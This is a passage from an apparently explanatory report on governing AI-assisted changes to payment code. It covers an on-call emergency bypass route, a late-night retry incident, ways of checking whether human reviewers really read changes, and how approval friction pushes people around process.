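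Google bases its case for error budgets on its own experience, not on a comparison of similar teams with and without them. In 2020, well after Google had published the method, nearly 54 percent of survey respondents did not have the kind of reliability targets that error budgets require (McCoy and Forsgren, *SLO Adoption and Usage in Site Reliability Engineering*, 2020).

### An emergency route

Some repairs can't wait for the usual review, and engineers will find an unofficial way to make them quickly if there is no official one. At the shop, only the engineer on call for payments may use the emergency route. An agent cannot open it, and marking a chat message "urgent" does not open it either. The offshore rules are a useful model because they require everyone to know at all times who has final authority, including when it passes to someone else. In Anthropic's example of a late-night incident,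 anyone in the Slack channel can guide the response and act on it. Such open participation helps collect ideas, but it is a poor way to decide who may change a payment system.

GitHub (2026) now lets administrators give an individual user the right to bypass a repository's rules. Since on-call duty rotates, a team should grant this right for one shift at a time, or eventually every engineer in the rotation will have it.

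For each bypass, the shop must record the reason, the exact code and commands, the agent's transcript, and who was told. GitHub's audit log is not enough because, according to Panther's *GitHub Audit logs queries*, it shows that someone bypassed branch protection but not what they did while bypassing it. Each bypass also opens a review task, which an independent reviewer must finish by noon the next working day. If nobody does, the team rolls back the change, or stops other payment releases if a rollback would be unsafe.

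Suppose a support manager writes in the payments channel at 11:10 on a Thursday night: "Bank is slow and payments are failing. Urgent, please make it retry." Two payments a second are failing, which is one in ten. Within five minutes, an agent has written the retry code, and its tests pass.

The on-call engineer first looks for a remedy that needs no new code. Nobody has released anything since Tuesday, so a rollback won't help. A tested switch can show customers a page asking them not to pay again while the shop checks their payment. The engineer turns it on and calls a second engineer to review the retry.

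Waiting 20 minutes for the reviewer is justified, even though it would leave another 2,400 payments unresolved. If the bank took the money in half of the failed payments, a faulty retry that nobody notices until eight in the morning could charge about 30,000 customers twice.

The second engineer doesn't answer, so after 20 minutes the on-call engineer uses the emergency route, which allows a release to only 1 percent of payments. Before releasing the change, the on-call engineer reads the code, finds that it creates a new purchase number for each attempt, and corrects it. In the next half hour, about 36 payments in that 1 percent fail on the first attempt, and the bank has already taken the money for about 18 of them, which is enough to test the correction. The engineer compares the bank's charges with the shop's orders and finds no duplicates. At 12:15 the second engineer wakes up, reads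 the change and approves a wider release.

The on-call engineer is now partly the author, so someone else does the review on Friday. That reviewer notices that the order service also retries, which multiplies the load on a bank that is already struggling. The team removes one of the two retries that afternoon.

### Checking whether reviewers are really reading

Each of the following measures can warn a company that its reviews have become a formality, and each has weaknesses:

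| Measure | Warning sign | How it can mislead | How people can game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal rate | Reviewers never send back a critical change | Authors may be fixing faults before they submit | Object to something trivial, then approve |
| Time per line | A second or two per line of payment code | An open window doesn't mean someone is reading | Leave the PR open over lunch |
| Planted faults | Reviewers approve most of them | They may be easier to find than real faults | Warn colleagues that a test is under way |
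| Approvals without comment | The share rises as the queue grows | A careful reader may have nothing to add | Write "looks good" |
| Rollback drills | The drill takes much longer than the plan allows | The test system may hold far less data | Announce the drill and pick an easy service |

Planted faults are the most direct test, because the company knows the right answer. A tester puts a fault into a realistic PR, such as a retry that creates a new purchase number, and a separate block prevents the PR from merging even if the reviewer approves it. If reviewers catch 8 of 20 faults, the measured rate is 40 percent, but the true rate could be anywhere from about 19 to 64 percent. If they catch 40 of 100, the range narrows to about 30 to 50 percent. At half an hour each, 100 reviews would take 50 hours of reviewers' time. A company could spread the test over a year, and it shouldn't use a handful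 of results to rank individuals.

Review time per line is harder to interpret. Anthropic expects it to fall once tests catch what reviewers used to catch, and treats this as a sign of success. But it also falls when people start skimming, so a company that sees it fall should check whether reviewers still catch planted faults.

Drills need a follow-up as well. The offshore rules require realistic scenarios and a critique of each drill to find and correct weaknesses.

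The Deepwater Horizon explosion shows what can happen when a company tracks the wrong safety measure. On the day of the explosion, people on the rig were celebrating a record low injury rate. The rig's operator tracked how many safety observation cards the crew filled in each day, but the cards dealt mostly with personal injuries, not the risk of a blowout, and workers feared that reporting a problem on a card could get someone fired.

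Counts of merged changes or AI use are similarly flawed because both can rise while review gets worse. *Goldman Sachs' tech boss says tracking individual AI usage isn't useful* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the bank can see how much each employee uses AI, but its chief information officer, Marco Argenti, doesn't find that useful. He compared it to "looking at only one player on the field", who may move more without the team scoring more goals. He prefers to measure how fast a team develops a feature, and says a productive team's backlog shrinks quickly. Google has begun to consider AI use when it evaluates some software engineers, though managers can ignore it.

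Argenti's reasons concern productivity, not safety. His measure avoids rewarding pointless AI use, but a team can still finish features faster by skimping on review. The shop could use this measure for the payments team if it also tracked change failure rate and the share of planted faults that reviewers catch.

### When friction pushes people around the process

All of these practices slow people down, and the delay may do more harm than the faults the practices prevent. Research on approval boards partly supports this worry, since external approval was associated with slower delivery and no fewer failures. People who find a process too slow may also bypass it, as someone at Amazon reportedly did before the outage that lost the company the most orders.

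The best response to delivery pressure is to slow down only the few dangerous changes and make the approved route easy to use. If 5 of the payments team's 80 weekly changes could double-charge customers, a four-hour wait for a second reader need delay only those 5. Anthropic recommends approving safe, routine commands in advance so that people don't tire of permission prompts. When a hook blocks an action, its message should include the reason and how to get approval. Havinga and colleagues found that crews readily stopped a job when they had another way to finish it, which also supports making the approved route easy.

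A company can also record how long people wait at each approval gate, as Anthropic suggests, and count how often engineers use the emergency route. If they use it every week, the normal route is probably too slow. The company should then find out how long a payments reviewer takes to respond before it adds another rule.
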